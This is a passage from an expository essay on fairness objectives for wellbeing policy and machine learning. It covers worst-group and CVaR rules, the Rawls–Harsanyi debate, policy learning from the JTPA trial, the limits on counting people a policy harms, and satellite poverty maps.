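Here the v's are any probabilities that add up to 1. The designer's expected wellbeing is then

$$\gamma \left[ p_1 m_1 + \dots + p_K m_K \right] + (1-\gamma) \left[ v_1 m_1 + \dots + v_K m_K \right]$$

The adversary can't change the first part, which is γ times the population average. The second part is smallest when all of v goes to the worst-off group. The designer should therefore maximize

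$$\gamma \times \text{average} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{worst-off group's score}$$

Under policy A, the majority scored 7.2 and the 5% minority 4.0, and under policy B they scored 7.0 and 6.0. With a weight of γ = 0.9 on the population average and 0.1 on the worst-off group, A scores 6.74 overall and B 6.86. A scores higher only if γ is above about 0.96, so even a small weight on the worst-off group is enough to protect the minority here.

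If each "group" is a single person, the average over the worst-off share (CVaR) is a limiting case of the Gini family. It gives equal weight to everyone in that share and no weight to anyone else.

### Reducing harm and raising welfare

Rules between the average and the worst group can give different answers depending on whether a planner counts harms or benefits. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, starts from standard axioms of welfare economics. One of them is that multiplying every group's score by the same positive number must not change the ranking of the options. Together with a few additions, the axioms leave only power means, where s is a group's score and t is an exponent:

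$$\left( p_1 s_1^{\,t} + \dots + p_K s_K^{\,t} \right)^{1/t}$$

An exponent of 1 gives the average, and an exponent of 0 gives the geometric mean. When the scores are harms, a fair rule needs an exponent of at least 1, and a larger exponent gives more weight to the groups with the most harm. When the scores are benefits, the exponent must be at most 1, and a smaller exponent gives more weight to the groups with the least benefit.

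Suppose two models each make predictions for the same two groups, which are equal in size. One model is wrong for 1% of the first group and 9% of the second, while the other is wrong for 6% of each.

| | Unequal model | Equal model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 1% and 9% | 6% and 6% | |
| Harm, with an exponent of 2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | Equal |
| Accuracy | 99% and 91% | 94% and 94% | |
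| Welfare, by the geometric mean | 94.9 | 94.0 | Unequal |

Both rules favor equality, but they respond to ratios between groups. One error rate is nine times the other, whereas 99% accuracy is only about 9% higher than 91%. If every error rate were ten times as high, one model would have accuracies of 90% and 10%, and the other would have 40% for both groups. The harm rule would still favor the equal model, and the geometric mean would now favor it too.

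A planner can run into the same problem by converting life satisfaction into a "loss", such as the shortfall from 10. Cousins notes that the problem doesn't affect the average or the worst-group objective. It doesn't affect CVaR either, because subtracting every score from 10 leaves the same people in the worst-off share. For other rules, the planner has to decide whether to treat the difference between 8 and 9 as a small difference in benefit or a halving of the shortfall.

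Cousins also tried exponents from 1 to 32 when training a model to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. As the exponent rose, most of the early improvement went to Black people, who made up 9.6% of the population and had a high loss. At larger exponents, the loss fell sharply for Native Americans, who made up about 1% and had an even higher loss. But the model overfitted the small groups, so it did worse for them on new data than on the training data.

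### A group that no policy can help

In machine learning, one model can sometimes serve every group well. On Waterbirds, a model that classifies by the bird instead of the background works for all four groups. Cousins remarks that fairness is an uninteresting problem in such cases, because the obvious solution is to satisfy everyone. Wellbeing policies can't satisfy everyone, because budgets are limited and some people have problems that no available policy can solve.

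Suppose 2% of a population have a painful illness, and no policy can raise their average life satisfaction above 3.0. Another 18% are poor, and the remaining 80% are neither. The table shows three policies and the largest regret under each. A group's regret is the gap between its score under a policy and its best score under any of the three.

| | Ill (2%) | Poor (18%) | Others (80%) | Average | Largest regret |
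|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.96 | 1.0 |
| Policy E | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.74 | 0.5 |
| Policy F | 3.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 6.91 | 0.4 |

Maximin ranks these policies equally because the worst-off group scores 3.0 under each. A policy that left the whole population at 3.0 would also tie with them. Three common modifications to maximin break the tie, and each ranks a different policy first.

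**Mixing in the average** selects D, whatever the weights, because the worst-off group's score is the same under all three policies, so only the average differs. The poor do worse under D than under E or F, but the mix gives extra weight only to the worst-off group. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, add that it is hard to say what any particular weight means in practice.

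**Breaking ties by the next-worst group** selects E. Chen and Hooker prefer it to plain maximin because it takes account of all disadvantaged groups. Used alone, it would still rank E above D if E gave the poor only 0.1 points more than D and the 80% two points less. They therefore combine it with a concern for total wellbeing, giving priority only to people whose wellbeing is within a chosen distance of the lowest. That distance is easier to discuss than an abstract weight because it is in the same units as wellbeing.

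**Minimizing the largest regret** selects F. The ill can't be helped, so they have no regret under any policy and don't affect the choice. Konti and colleagues used regret for a similar reason with hospitals that had less informative tests. Chen and Hooker describe a related rule from bargaining theory, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If the poor would score 5.0 and the others 7.0 without any new policy, F gives both groups exactly 60% of that gain.

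Regret also has drawbacks. It treats a shortfall of 0.4 points as equally serious for someone who could have scored 3 and someone who could have scored 9. It also depends on which policies are being compared. For example, a new policy G might give the ill and the poor a score of 1.0 and the others 8.4. Nobody would adopt G, because it has a lower average than D and is far worse for both small groups. But it raises the best possible score for the majority to 8.4, so the largest regrets become 1.0 for D, 1.4 for E and 1.1 for F, and the planner should now switch from F to D.

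Regret is also harder to measure for wellbeing. A developer can estimate the lowest achievable error for a group by training a model on that group alone. A planner would have to know how well off each group could have been under policies that no one has tried. Both need group labels, so neither can compute the regret of a hidden group. CVaR needs no labels, and it breaks the tie if the protected share is larger than 2%. With α = 20%, for example, the worst-off share averages 4.8 under D, 5.7 under E and 5.3 under F.

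### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. One argument for it is that people in the original position would follow the maximin rule. That rule is usually a poor guide. Someone who followed it would choose a gamble that pays 0.01 or 1 over one that pays 0 or 100. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this cautious choice is sensible if the person needs 0.01 to stay alive.

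Rawls thought maximin is reasonable if people could accept the worst outcome it leads to, care relatively little about getting more than that, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He also listed a lack of any sound basis for estimating probabilities, but later said this condition plays a minor role. He thought choosing the basic structure of a society is such a case, because the choice is permanent and affects everything a person can go on to do.

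These conditions don't fit the choice between D, E and F, where the ill are equally badly off whatever the planner does. The difference principle also applies to what Rawls called primary goods, such as income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect, so a government that maximizes the lowest life-satisfaction score is applying his formula to a different quantity. Rawls also ranked the principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

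*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) attacks the principle with counterexamples. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. The first is otherwise healthy. The second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. The principle requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off, although the first would gain far more from it.

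Rawls replied that maximin is a principle for whole societies, not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi answered that scale makes no difference, since a country also has to decide whether scarce medical resources should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly sick. Harsanyi's answer is convincing for wellbeing policy, because many public decisions are of this kind. Suppose a policy H gave the ill a wellbeing score of 2.9, the poor 6.5 and everyone else 8.0. Maximin would rank H below a policy that left the whole population at 3.0. Breaking ties by the next-worst group wouldn't change this ranking, because the lowest scores under the two policies, 2.9 and 3.0, aren't tied.

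Harsanyi proposes that people in the original position should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility. He sees no rational justification for following maximin, which amounts to acting as if one were almost certain to end up as the worst-off person. Defenders of Rawls reply that gambling with basic liberties for an unknown chance of more income would be reckless. Harsanyi accepts that the two theories usually recommend similar policies, and that maximin is a useful approximation in problems such as setting tax rates because it requires fewer comparisons between people's utilities.

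Average life satisfaction favors policy A, but average utility may not. Utility in Harsanyi's sense measures how much people care about an outcome, as shown by the risks they would take to get it. People might care much more about avoiding a fall in life satisfaction from 5 to 4 than about a rise from 7.0 to 7.2.

Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, place Harsanyi and Rawls at opposite ends of a scale of risk aversion. A person behind the veil applies a function φ to the score u of each possible identity and averages the results:

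$$p_1\,\varphi(u_1) + \dots + p_K\,\varphi(u_K)$$

If φ is a straight line, this is Harsanyi's rule. If φ flattens out as scores rise, low scores matter more, and with unlimited risk aversion only the lowest score matters, as in Rawls. Policy A still ranks above policy B if φ is a square root or a logarithm, but B ranks higher by a small margin if φ(u) = −1/u. A fairly strong aversion to risk is therefore enough to protect the minority without ignoring everyone else.

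### Two reasons for the same formula

A planner might give priority to the worst-off for moral reasons, or might prepare for the worst case because the population is uncertain. Cousins gives the example of a model that developers use in several regions with different populations. Even if they care only about average performance, they may want the model to do well whatever share of the population each group makes up.

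Suppose a planner wants the highest average but knows only that the minority is between 2% and 10% of the population. Both policies have their lowest average at 10%, where A gives 6.88 and B gives 6.90, so a cautious planner picks B. If a census then finds that the minority is 5% of the population, A gives 7.04 and B gives 6.95, so this planner should switch to A. Someone who picked B because the minority is worse off has no reason to switch.

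Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the maximin rule for distributing goods and the maximin rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and tries to defend the first without relying on the second. Cousins agrees that people help needy groups because it is right, not because they expect to join them. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that even the disagreement over probabilities in the original position comes from different moral ideals, not from a technical dispute about decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities can also be read morally, as giving everyone's interests equal weight.

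The reason for protecting the worst group affects how a designer should choose α, the smallest protected share. If the aim is to guard against a hidden group of unknown size, α should reflect how small such a group could plausibly be. Once researchers have found and labeled the group, the designer can judge its results directly. If the aim is to give priority to people who are badly off, choosing α is a moral judgment about how many people deserve that priority, and finding the group doesn't change it.

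### Levelling down

Levelling down means making better-off people worse off without benefiting anyone. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit uses it as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Egalitarians can agree that it would be wrong overall, since they care about more than equality, but the objection is that it would not be an improvement in any respect.

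Maximin is less exposed to this objection than a rule that requires equality. It never ranks levelling down above the alternative, but it can rank the two equally, which is why a policy that puts everyone at 3.0 ties with D, E and F. A developer who must equalize error rates has a stronger incentive to level down, because making more mistakes on the majority satisfies the rule. Raising the majority's loss isn't levelling down when it is needed to reduce the minority's loss, as it was in the straight-line example from Stanford's course.

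*Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the levelling down objection and that it gives them no reason to abandon their view. One possible reply is that inequality harms the people who have less, so they benefit when it disappears. *Another Defence of the Priority View* rejects this reply with an example set before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. If the reply were right, people in Europe would have benefited whenever better-off people in America, whom they had never heard of, suffered a misfortune.

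Parfit describes an alternative called the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. How much priority someone gets depends on how well off they are in absolute terms, not on how they compare with others. Parfit gives the analogy of people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On this view, levelling down is therefore not an improvement in any respect.

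A planner can apply the Priority View using Liang and Lu's formula, treating the curve of φ as moral priority instead of risk aversion. With φ(u) = −1/u, policy F ranks above D and E. A small gain for someone at 3.0 counts 6.25 times as much as the same gain for someone at 7.5, so if a treatment for the ill became available, the planner would still fund it even if the same money could achieve much more elsewhere. But policy H, which lowers the score of the ill by 0.1 and gives everyone else large gains, ranks above D, E and F.

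The Priority View doesn't determine how steep φ should be. Parfit says people must judge when benefits to the better-off outweigh benefits to the worse-off. A planner who applies the formula to individual scores doesn't need group labels, but unlike maximin, the formula lets a small gain for a large enough majority outweigh a serious loss for a hidden group.

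## Can a policy be chosen to raise the welfare of the worst-off share?

A planner can use data from a randomized trial to choose a policy to raise the average outcome of the worst-off share of people, without knowing which groups they belong to. But the trial usually can't show how many people the policy would harm, because that depends on how the same people would have done without it.

Policy learning means using data from trials or past decisions to choose a rule for who gets a treatment, such as job training or a medicine, based on people's recorded characteristics. The rule is called a policy, and researchers usually look for the one with the highest average outcome.

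Nobody in a trial gets both options, so researchers must estimate how each rule would have turned out. Suppose a trial offers training to a random two-thirds of applicants. To evaluate a rule, researchers can take the applicants whose assignment in the trial matches the rule. Each person offered training counts as 1.5 people, because the chance of an offer was two in three, and each person not offered it counts as three, because the chance of that was one in three. The weighted average of their outcomes estimates the average under the rule. With ordinary records, researchers must also estimate each person's chance of treatment and assume that the records include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

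### Maximizing the average of the worst-off share

Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, choose the rule with the highest average outcome among the worst-off share α. Write π for the rule and Q(t) for the outcome of the person who ranks a fraction t of the way up from the bottom under that rule. Then

$$W_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha Q_\pi(t)\, dt$$

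This is the worst-off-share average (CVaR) of the rule's outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the lowest outcome. Like CVaR for losses, it is a DRO objective.

The worst-off people under one rule may not be the worst-off under another. Training, for example, might lift one person out of the bottom quarter and leave another in their place. Researchers therefore search for the rule and the threshold together, using the threshold formula for CVaR with the signs reversed because higher outcomes are better. They can't identify the bottom quarter first and then find the best rule for it, because its members depend on the rule.

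For a given threshold, only shortfalls below it matter. If the threshold is $2,000, raising someone's earnings from $500 to $1,500 counts in full, but raising them from $10,000 to $20,000 does not count. If any rule is allowed, the best one is to train people with given characteristics whenever training reduces their expected shortfall.

Fan and colleagues predict these shortfalls with machine learning, then correct the predictions using weighted outcomes from the data. Each person's prediction comes from a model fitted to other people's records. These steps limit how much prediction errors affect the choice of rule. As with prediction, a small α still makes the estimates less stable.

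### The job-training experiment

Fan and colleagues applied the method to 9,223 people in the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, an American trial that randomly made two-thirds of applicants eligible for training and help finding a job. The outcome was earnings over the following 30 months. The rules in the table base eligibility on a weighted sum of years of education and previous earnings.

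| Average earnings | Rule for the bottom 25% | Rule for the bottom 30% | Rule for the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | $531 | $525 | $453 |
| Bottom 30% | $899 | $918 | $843 |
| Everyone | $15,773 | $16,093 | $16,673 |

The rule that maximizes the overall average leaves the bottom quarter with 14.6% less than it would get under the rule designed for it. The rule for the bottom quarter lowers the overall average by only 5.4%. From comparisons like these, Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want more equality should set α at about 0.25 or 0.3.

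The trade looks much worse in dollars. The bottom quarter's average rises by $78, while the overall average falls by $900. The other three-quarters therefore lose an average of about $1,226 each, and together they lose about $47 for every dollar the bottom quarter gains. A dollar matters more to someone who earns very little, but it would have to matter far more to justify this trade. A planner who weighted equal percentage changes equally would be roughly indifferent between the two rules, since a quarter of people gain about 17% and the rest lose about 6%.

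The rule for the bottom 30% is a better compromise. It gives the bottom quarter $72 of the $78 gain and lowers the overall average by $580 instead of $900. None of these figures include the cost of training. The rule for the bottom quarter offers training to only 35% of people and the rule for the bottom 30% to 51%, so both would probably cost less than maximizing the average. (A more flexible version of the average-maximizing rule offers training to 95%.)

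The gain for the bottom quarter is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the $531 estimate runs from $439 to $622, which includes the $453 estimate under the average-maximizing rule. A more cautious interval, which allows for several rules being equally good, runs from $146 to $915. Both rules were evaluated on the same people, so the difference between them may be more precise than these intervals suggest. But choosing the rule that looks best in a sample tends to exaggerate its benefits. In simulations with 10,000 records from an artificial population modeled on the trial, the estimate for the bottom quarter was $44 too high on average.

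The results offer little reassurance about hidden groups. Under the rule for the bottom quarter, any group that makes up at least 25% of the population has average earnings of at least $531, subject to estimation error, but this floor is far below the overall average of nearly $16,000. The rule also can't direct training to a hidden group unless education or previous earnings help distinguish its members.

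The objective does not measure inequality within the worst-off share. Moving $100 from the poorest person to someone slightly less poor leaves its value unchanged if both stay in the bottom quarter. A Gini welfare function, which gives more weight to each lower rank, would fall. To limit losses among better-off people, Fan and colleagues suggest that future work add a constraint that, at every level of earnings, the rule must leave no more people below that level than there would be without the program.

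### Protection against a different population

Other robust methods are designed for using a policy in a different population, which is not the same as giving priority to the worst-off. For changes in group proportions, *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* scores a rule by how much better it does than the opposite rule, which treats exactly the people the original rule leaves untreated.

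The result can depend on this choice of comparison. Suppose training raises average earnings by $2,000 in one group and lowers them by $500 in another, and the planner must train everyone or no one. If the population could consist entirely of either group, the worst-case scores are as follows.

| | Compared with the opposite rule | Compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | −$500 | −$500 |
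| Train no one | −$2,000 | $0 |

The planner trains everyone if withholding a benefit counts as a loss, and no one if it doesn't. The paper compares a rule with its opposite, but notes that its analysis also applies when the rule is compared with no training.

The paper also tests robustness to changes in people's recorded characteristics, using simulated data modeled on a Californian welfare-to-work program. Better-educated people benefited more from the program in the three training counties but less in the three test counties. A version based on CVaR did significantly better than ordinary policy learning in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. The method's guarantee doesn't explain this success, because it covers changes in who is in the population, not in how the program affects people with the same characteristics.

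Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, does allow the outcomes of similar people to change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which outcomes must move to turn one into the other. If this distance can be at most δ, the worst case for people with characteristics x who get treatment a is

$$\max\{\, m(x,a) - \delta,\; \text{lowest possible outcome} \,\}$$

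where m is their average outcome in the original data. As long as no average reaches the lowest possible outcome, every rule loses the same amount, δ, so the ranking of rules doesn't change. In the earlier example, policies A and B had average life satisfaction of 7.04 and 6.95. With δ = 0.5 their worst cases are 6.54 and 6.45, so A still ranks first, although it harms the minority.

The ranking can change when outcomes are close to the minimum, but not necessarily in favor of the worst-off. For example, earnings can't fall below zero. If δ is $600, a program that raises a group's average earnings from $300 to $500 gets no credit, because the worst case is zero either way. Using data from American welfare-to-work experiments in the 1980s, Kido found that the robust rule did better than the ordinary one in a new population, but this doesn't show that the poorest people gained.

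### Who is worst off, and who is harmed?

If a policy moves one person's life satisfaction from 3 to 7 and another's from 7 to 3, the distribution of scores stays the same. The average, the minimum and the average for the worst-off share therefore stay the same, although one person has lost four points. No objective that depends only on the distribution of outcomes can reflect this harm.

In *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, Cui and Han (2025) distinguish people who would be worst off without a treatment from those whom the treatment affects worst. An example with four people shows that neither group has to include the person who is worst off once the policy is in place.

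| | Without the policy | With the policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Carla | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Dev | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Ana is worst off without the policy, Ben is worst off with it, and the policy harms Carla the most. The average of the worst-off quarter rises from 2 to 3, so the objective favors the policy. Carla's loss doesn't affect the objective because she is still better off than Ben. Ignoring her loss is reasonable if the aim is to help people with low wellbeing, but it is a serious omission if the planner thinks making someone worse off needs a special justification.

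### Why a trial can't count the people harmed

A randomized trial shows the distribution of outcomes with and without a treatment, but not how each person's outcome would have differed between the two. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which the click rate is 50% under both the old and the new design. Even a larger trial would not show whether the new design affects nobody or makes every user who would have clicked under the old one stop and every other user start.

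Kallus proves that the share of people harmed is identifiable only in special cases. When everyone switches from no treatment to treatment, the share is identifiable only if people with the same recorded characteristics would all have the same outcome under at least one of the two options. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) likewise treats the share as generally unidentifiable, even in randomized trials, and looks for narrower bounds on it.

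For a yes-or-no outcome, write μ₀ and μ₁ for the success rates without and with treatment among people with the same characteristics. The tightest possible bounds are

$$E\big[\max(\mu_0 - \mu_1,\, 0)\big] \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; E\big[\min(\mu_0,\, 1-\mu_1)\big]$$

Suppose a program raises the employment rate from 50% to 55%. With no other information, the share of people harmed, meaning those who would have a job without the program but not with it, could be anything from 0% to 45%. Now suppose the records also show that employment rises from 20% to 40% among the younger half and falls from 80% to 70% among the older half. The share of all people harmed must be between 5% and 25%. Offering the program only to younger people would lower that range to between 0% and 10% and raise overall employment to 60%.

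For outcomes such as life satisfaction, a planner may also want to know how much the worst-affected people lose. Suppose a policy has no average effect, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point with or without it. In *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), Kallus shows that this loss depends on the correlation between a person's scores with and without the policy. If the correlation is 1, nobody loses. If it is 0, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 points on average, and if it is −1, they lose 3.5. The trial data would look the same in all three cases.

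Recorded characteristics can still establish a minimum level of harm. In the employment example, the older half's employment rate falls by 10 percentage points. The worst-affected half of the population must do at least this badly, because by definition no other half does worse. In general, researchers estimate the average effect for each combination of characteristics, then average these estimates over the share α of the population with the lowest estimates. Apart from errors in the estimates, the true average effect on the worst-affected share can't be better than this.

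The average effect on the worst-affected share could be much worse than the estimate, because people with the same characteristics may respond differently. Researchers can bound the gap by assuming that nobody's effect is more than b below the average for similar people. The average effect on the worst-affected share is then at most b below the estimate. A larger b makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the guarantee.

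Kallus applied the method to a French trial of counseling for unemployed people to examine the effect of replacing a privately run program with a public one. The change would raise the share of people who found work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But with 90% confidence, the average effect was negative for a group containing about 56% of people. The change would not necessarily harm everyone in that group. If the overall effect is positive, fewer than half of all people can lose a job they would otherwise have found.

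The result depended on detailed records. Kallus found no significant risk when the analysis used only four characteristics: age, leaving high school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region. A planner who had only this information could easily have thought the change was safe.

### Choosing a rule by its effects on individuals

Cui and Han propose rules based on the distribution of individual effects. A cautious planner might treat people with given characteristics only if the effect at the 25th percentile is not negative, so that roughly three-quarters or more of them would not lose. A rule based on the median would make the choice that is better for the majority. Because the data usually narrow these percentiles only to a range, the planner chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret within that range.

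The ranges can be too wide to settle the decision. Cui and Han report ranges for six workers in the JTPA trial, using the 25th percentile. Without further assumptions, four of the six include both gains and losses. When they assume that people who would earn more with training also tend to earn more without it, only two ranges include both, but the recommendation changes for four workers.

These estimates are not reliable enough to act on. Adding an assumption can only narrow a correctly calculated range, but for two of the workers the new range doesn't overlap the old one. For one of them, the estimated effect changes from a clear gain to a clear loss. The errors in estimating or computing the ranges must therefore be large.

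## Have these objectives helped in measuring poverty and directing aid?

Robust training has done little so far to improve poverty estimates. In the most direct test, models were judged on urban or rural areas, whichever they did worse on, and group DRO did worse than average-loss training. Even a model that is more accurate for the worst group may not direct aid better, because who gets aid under a fixed budget depends on how the model ranks people, not on the size of its errors.

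Household surveys are expensive, and in most African countries at least four years pass between nationally representative surveys of consumption or assets. Researchers therefore make poverty maps by training models to estimate wealth from satellite images, which show clues such as roads, roofs, crops and lights at night. Programs in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have already used such maps to decide where aid goes.

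### The PovertyMap test

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for testing models on populations that differ from their training data. One of them, PovertyMap, covers 19,669 villages and neighborhoods in 23 African countries. A model uses a satellite image to predict the index of household assets that a survey would produce. It trains on 13 or 14 countries, and the main test uses countries not included in training. The researchers repeated this with five different divisions of the countries.

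They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 is perfect. They reported the correlation across all areas, and also the lower of the separate correlations for urban and rural areas.

The overall correlation between predicted and actual wealth can be high even if a model's predictions give almost no information about who is poor within a city. Suppose half of all areas are urban, with an average wealth of 1, and half are rural, with an average of −1, and wealth has a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A model that predicts 1 for every urban area and −1 for every rural area has an overall correlation of 0.71, although it makes the same prediction for rich and poor villages.

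| Correlation with actual wealth | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| All areas, countries seen in training | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| All areas, new countries | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Worse of urban and rural, countries seen in training | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Worse of urban and rural, new countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Group DRO did worse in every row. The results vary across the five divisions of countries, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for both figures in the last row. But Koh and colleagues point out that some divisions are harder than others for every method, so the comparison between methods is less noisy than the standard deviation suggests.

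The test is not quite fair to group DRO, which was trained to reduce the loss in the country where it was highest, while the last two rows show results for urban and rural areas. Its guarantee also covers only mixtures of the training countries, not new countries.

### Later results

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) fixes the first of these mismatches by training group DRO with urban and rural areas as its groups. Group DRO still did worse than average-loss training in new countries. Its correlation in the worse of the two area types was 0.38, with a wide margin of error of 0.15, against 0.48 for average-loss training. A method based on multicalibration reached 0.50, which is hardly better than average-loss training. *C-Mixup* (2022) lists 0.39 for group DRO and 0.50 for average-loss training, but its group DRO figure and margin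 are identical to those from WILDS, so this is probably the same result and not another test.

One possible explanation is that group DRO reduces squared error, while PovertyMap scores correlation. Suppose wealth has a variance of 1.0 among urban areas and 0.3 among rural areas, and the model's average squared errors are 0.6 and 0.24. If its predictions are well calibrated, the correlation in each group is

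$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{variance}}}$$

This gives 0.63 for urban areas and 0.45 for rural areas. Group DRO would focus on reducing the error in urban areas, where it is larger, but the rural areas would lower the model's benchmark score.

The same paper tested predictions of Americans' incomes, with occupations as the groups, and group DRO did better here. It reduced the error on new occupations by about 8% compared with average-loss training, as long as the researchers chose its settings by performance on the worst training group. When they used average performance instead, the gain almost disappeared. The multicalibration method reduced the error by about 13%.

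The latest PovertyMap result also slightly favors group DRO. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 6,034 images from 20 of the countries, grouped by country, and measured the average error in each. Compared with average-loss training, group DRO reduced the error in the worst country from 0.679 to 0.648 and the overall error from 0.504 to 0.492.

These are small gains on an index where countries' average wealth ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. Xu and colleagues also round the standard deviations across their five runs to 0.0, so the actual values could be nearly 0.05, more than the improvement in the worst country. Group DRO did worse than ordinary training where data was plentiful, with an average error of 0.376 against 0.256 for combinations of country and wealth level with more than 100 training images.

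Training on data from the places being mapped helped much more than changing the objective. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the same number of images, but drew them from all the countries, including the test countries. In the test countries, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.60 among rural areas and from 0.59 to 0.65 among urban areas. In the 2024 paper, a model trained on data from the test population reached 0.71 for the worse of urban and rural areas, far higher than any robust method achieved. A government that wants a better map of its rural poor would probably gain more from surveying some of its own villages than from changing how it trains the model.

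A worst-group objective can also apply to a map's stated uncertainty. A prediction interval is a range that should contain an area's true wealth a set share of the time, such as 90%. Intervals might meet that target overall but miss too often in rural areas. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) builds intervals that should meet the target in both urban and rural areas. On 7,535 areas from a version of the poverty data, intervals based on only one type of area could be too narrow and miss too often. With the robust method, the share of intervals containing the true wealth stayed close to the target even in the type of area where it did worse. The method doesn't make the wealth estimates more accurate, but a planner can use the intervals to judge when not to rely on them.

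### Maps that mostly separate town from country

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) examined how such errors would affect an aid program. They used surveys from Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country, they trained a model on a random three-quarters of the areas and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times.

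They then simulated a program that gives aid to the 20% of areas the model ranks as poorest. They ran the simulation nationwide, among urban areas only, and among rural areas only. The table shows the range across countries.

| | Nationwide | Urban areas only | Rural areas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with actual wealth | 0.71 to 0.83 | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.82 |
| Share of the poorest 20% that receives aid | 54% to 71% | 46% to 65% | 38% to 73% |

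The maps are useful, since choosing areas at random would reach 20% of the poorest ones. But in every country the rank correlation was clearly lower within at least one type of area, urban or rural, than it was nationwide. Much of the maps' accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban from rural areas. Outside India and the United States, a model that predicted only whether an area was urban had a rank correlation 0.07 to 0.26 lower than the wealth model's, so in some countries it ranked areas by wealth nearly as well.

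The group with the worse predictions also varied. In PovertyMap it was consistently rural areas. Aiken and colleagues found lower accuracy among rural areas in Colombia, Peru and the United States, but among urban areas in the other seven countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. A planner who relied on PovertyMap's pooled African result for Kenya could therefore protect rural areas when predictions are worse for urban ones.

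The nationwide programs also divided aid incorrectly between urban and rural areas. In eight countries, the rural share of aid was 1 to 5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the program had used the survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, it was 2 to 3 points higher.

Two kinds of error have opposite effects on how aid is split between rural and urban areas. Models tend to predict values too close to the average, so poor rural areas look richer than they are and lose aid. A model that treats buildings and roads as signs of wealth can miss poor neighborhoods in cities, so urban areas lose aid. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the first error has the larger effect in most of the countries they studied, and the second in the Philippines and the United States.

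One of the two corrections tested adds one constant to all urban predictions and another to all rural predictions, so that each group's average matches the survey data. This often brought the aid allocation closer to the right one. But it always moved aid toward rural areas, which could make the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States, and it gave rural areas in Mexico too much.

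The second correction sets a separate cutoff for each group, so that urban and rural areas each receive the share of aid calculated from the training data. This brought the allocation close to the right one in all ten countries. It is also simpler than robust training, because it changes the cutoffs without retraining the model.

Both corrections require labels showing which areas are urban. When Aiken and colleagues used labels predicted from the satellite images instead of the true ones, neither correction helped much. The wealth predictions already contain most of what the images show about urban areas, so the predicted labels may add little. Neither correction changes the order of areas within a group, so a program can give a city the right amount of aid and still send it to the wrong neighborhoods.

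### A target with no urban poor

In a study of Sri Lanka, the choice of what to predict left out urban poverty. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) studied 13,985 small administrative areas using mobile phone records and satellite data. They built an asset index from the 2012 census and trained models to recognize areas below a cutoff on that index. The cutoff labeled 1,925 areas as the poorest, all of them rural.

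Robust training can't protect people whose hardship the target doesn't record. If the target labels no urban area as poor, a model could classify every urban area as not poor and have zero loss there. Group DRO with urban and rural groups would then concentrate on rural areas. Minimizing the average loss over the examples with the highest losses wouldn't help either, because the model's mistakes about the urban poor don't add to the loss.

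When the best model selected a quarter of the areas, it found 83% of the poorest quarter as measured by the asset index, while ranking areas by darkness at night found 45%. But the model ranked urban areas less accurately than rural ones, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76. Algama and colleagues warn that having no urban areas below the cutoff doesn't mean there is no urban poverty, and that targeting aid within cities would need a measure of deprivation suited to cities.

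The index also differs from official estimates of who has too little to spend. Among 331 larger divisions, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption. A model that predicted the index perfectly would still miss the other eight.

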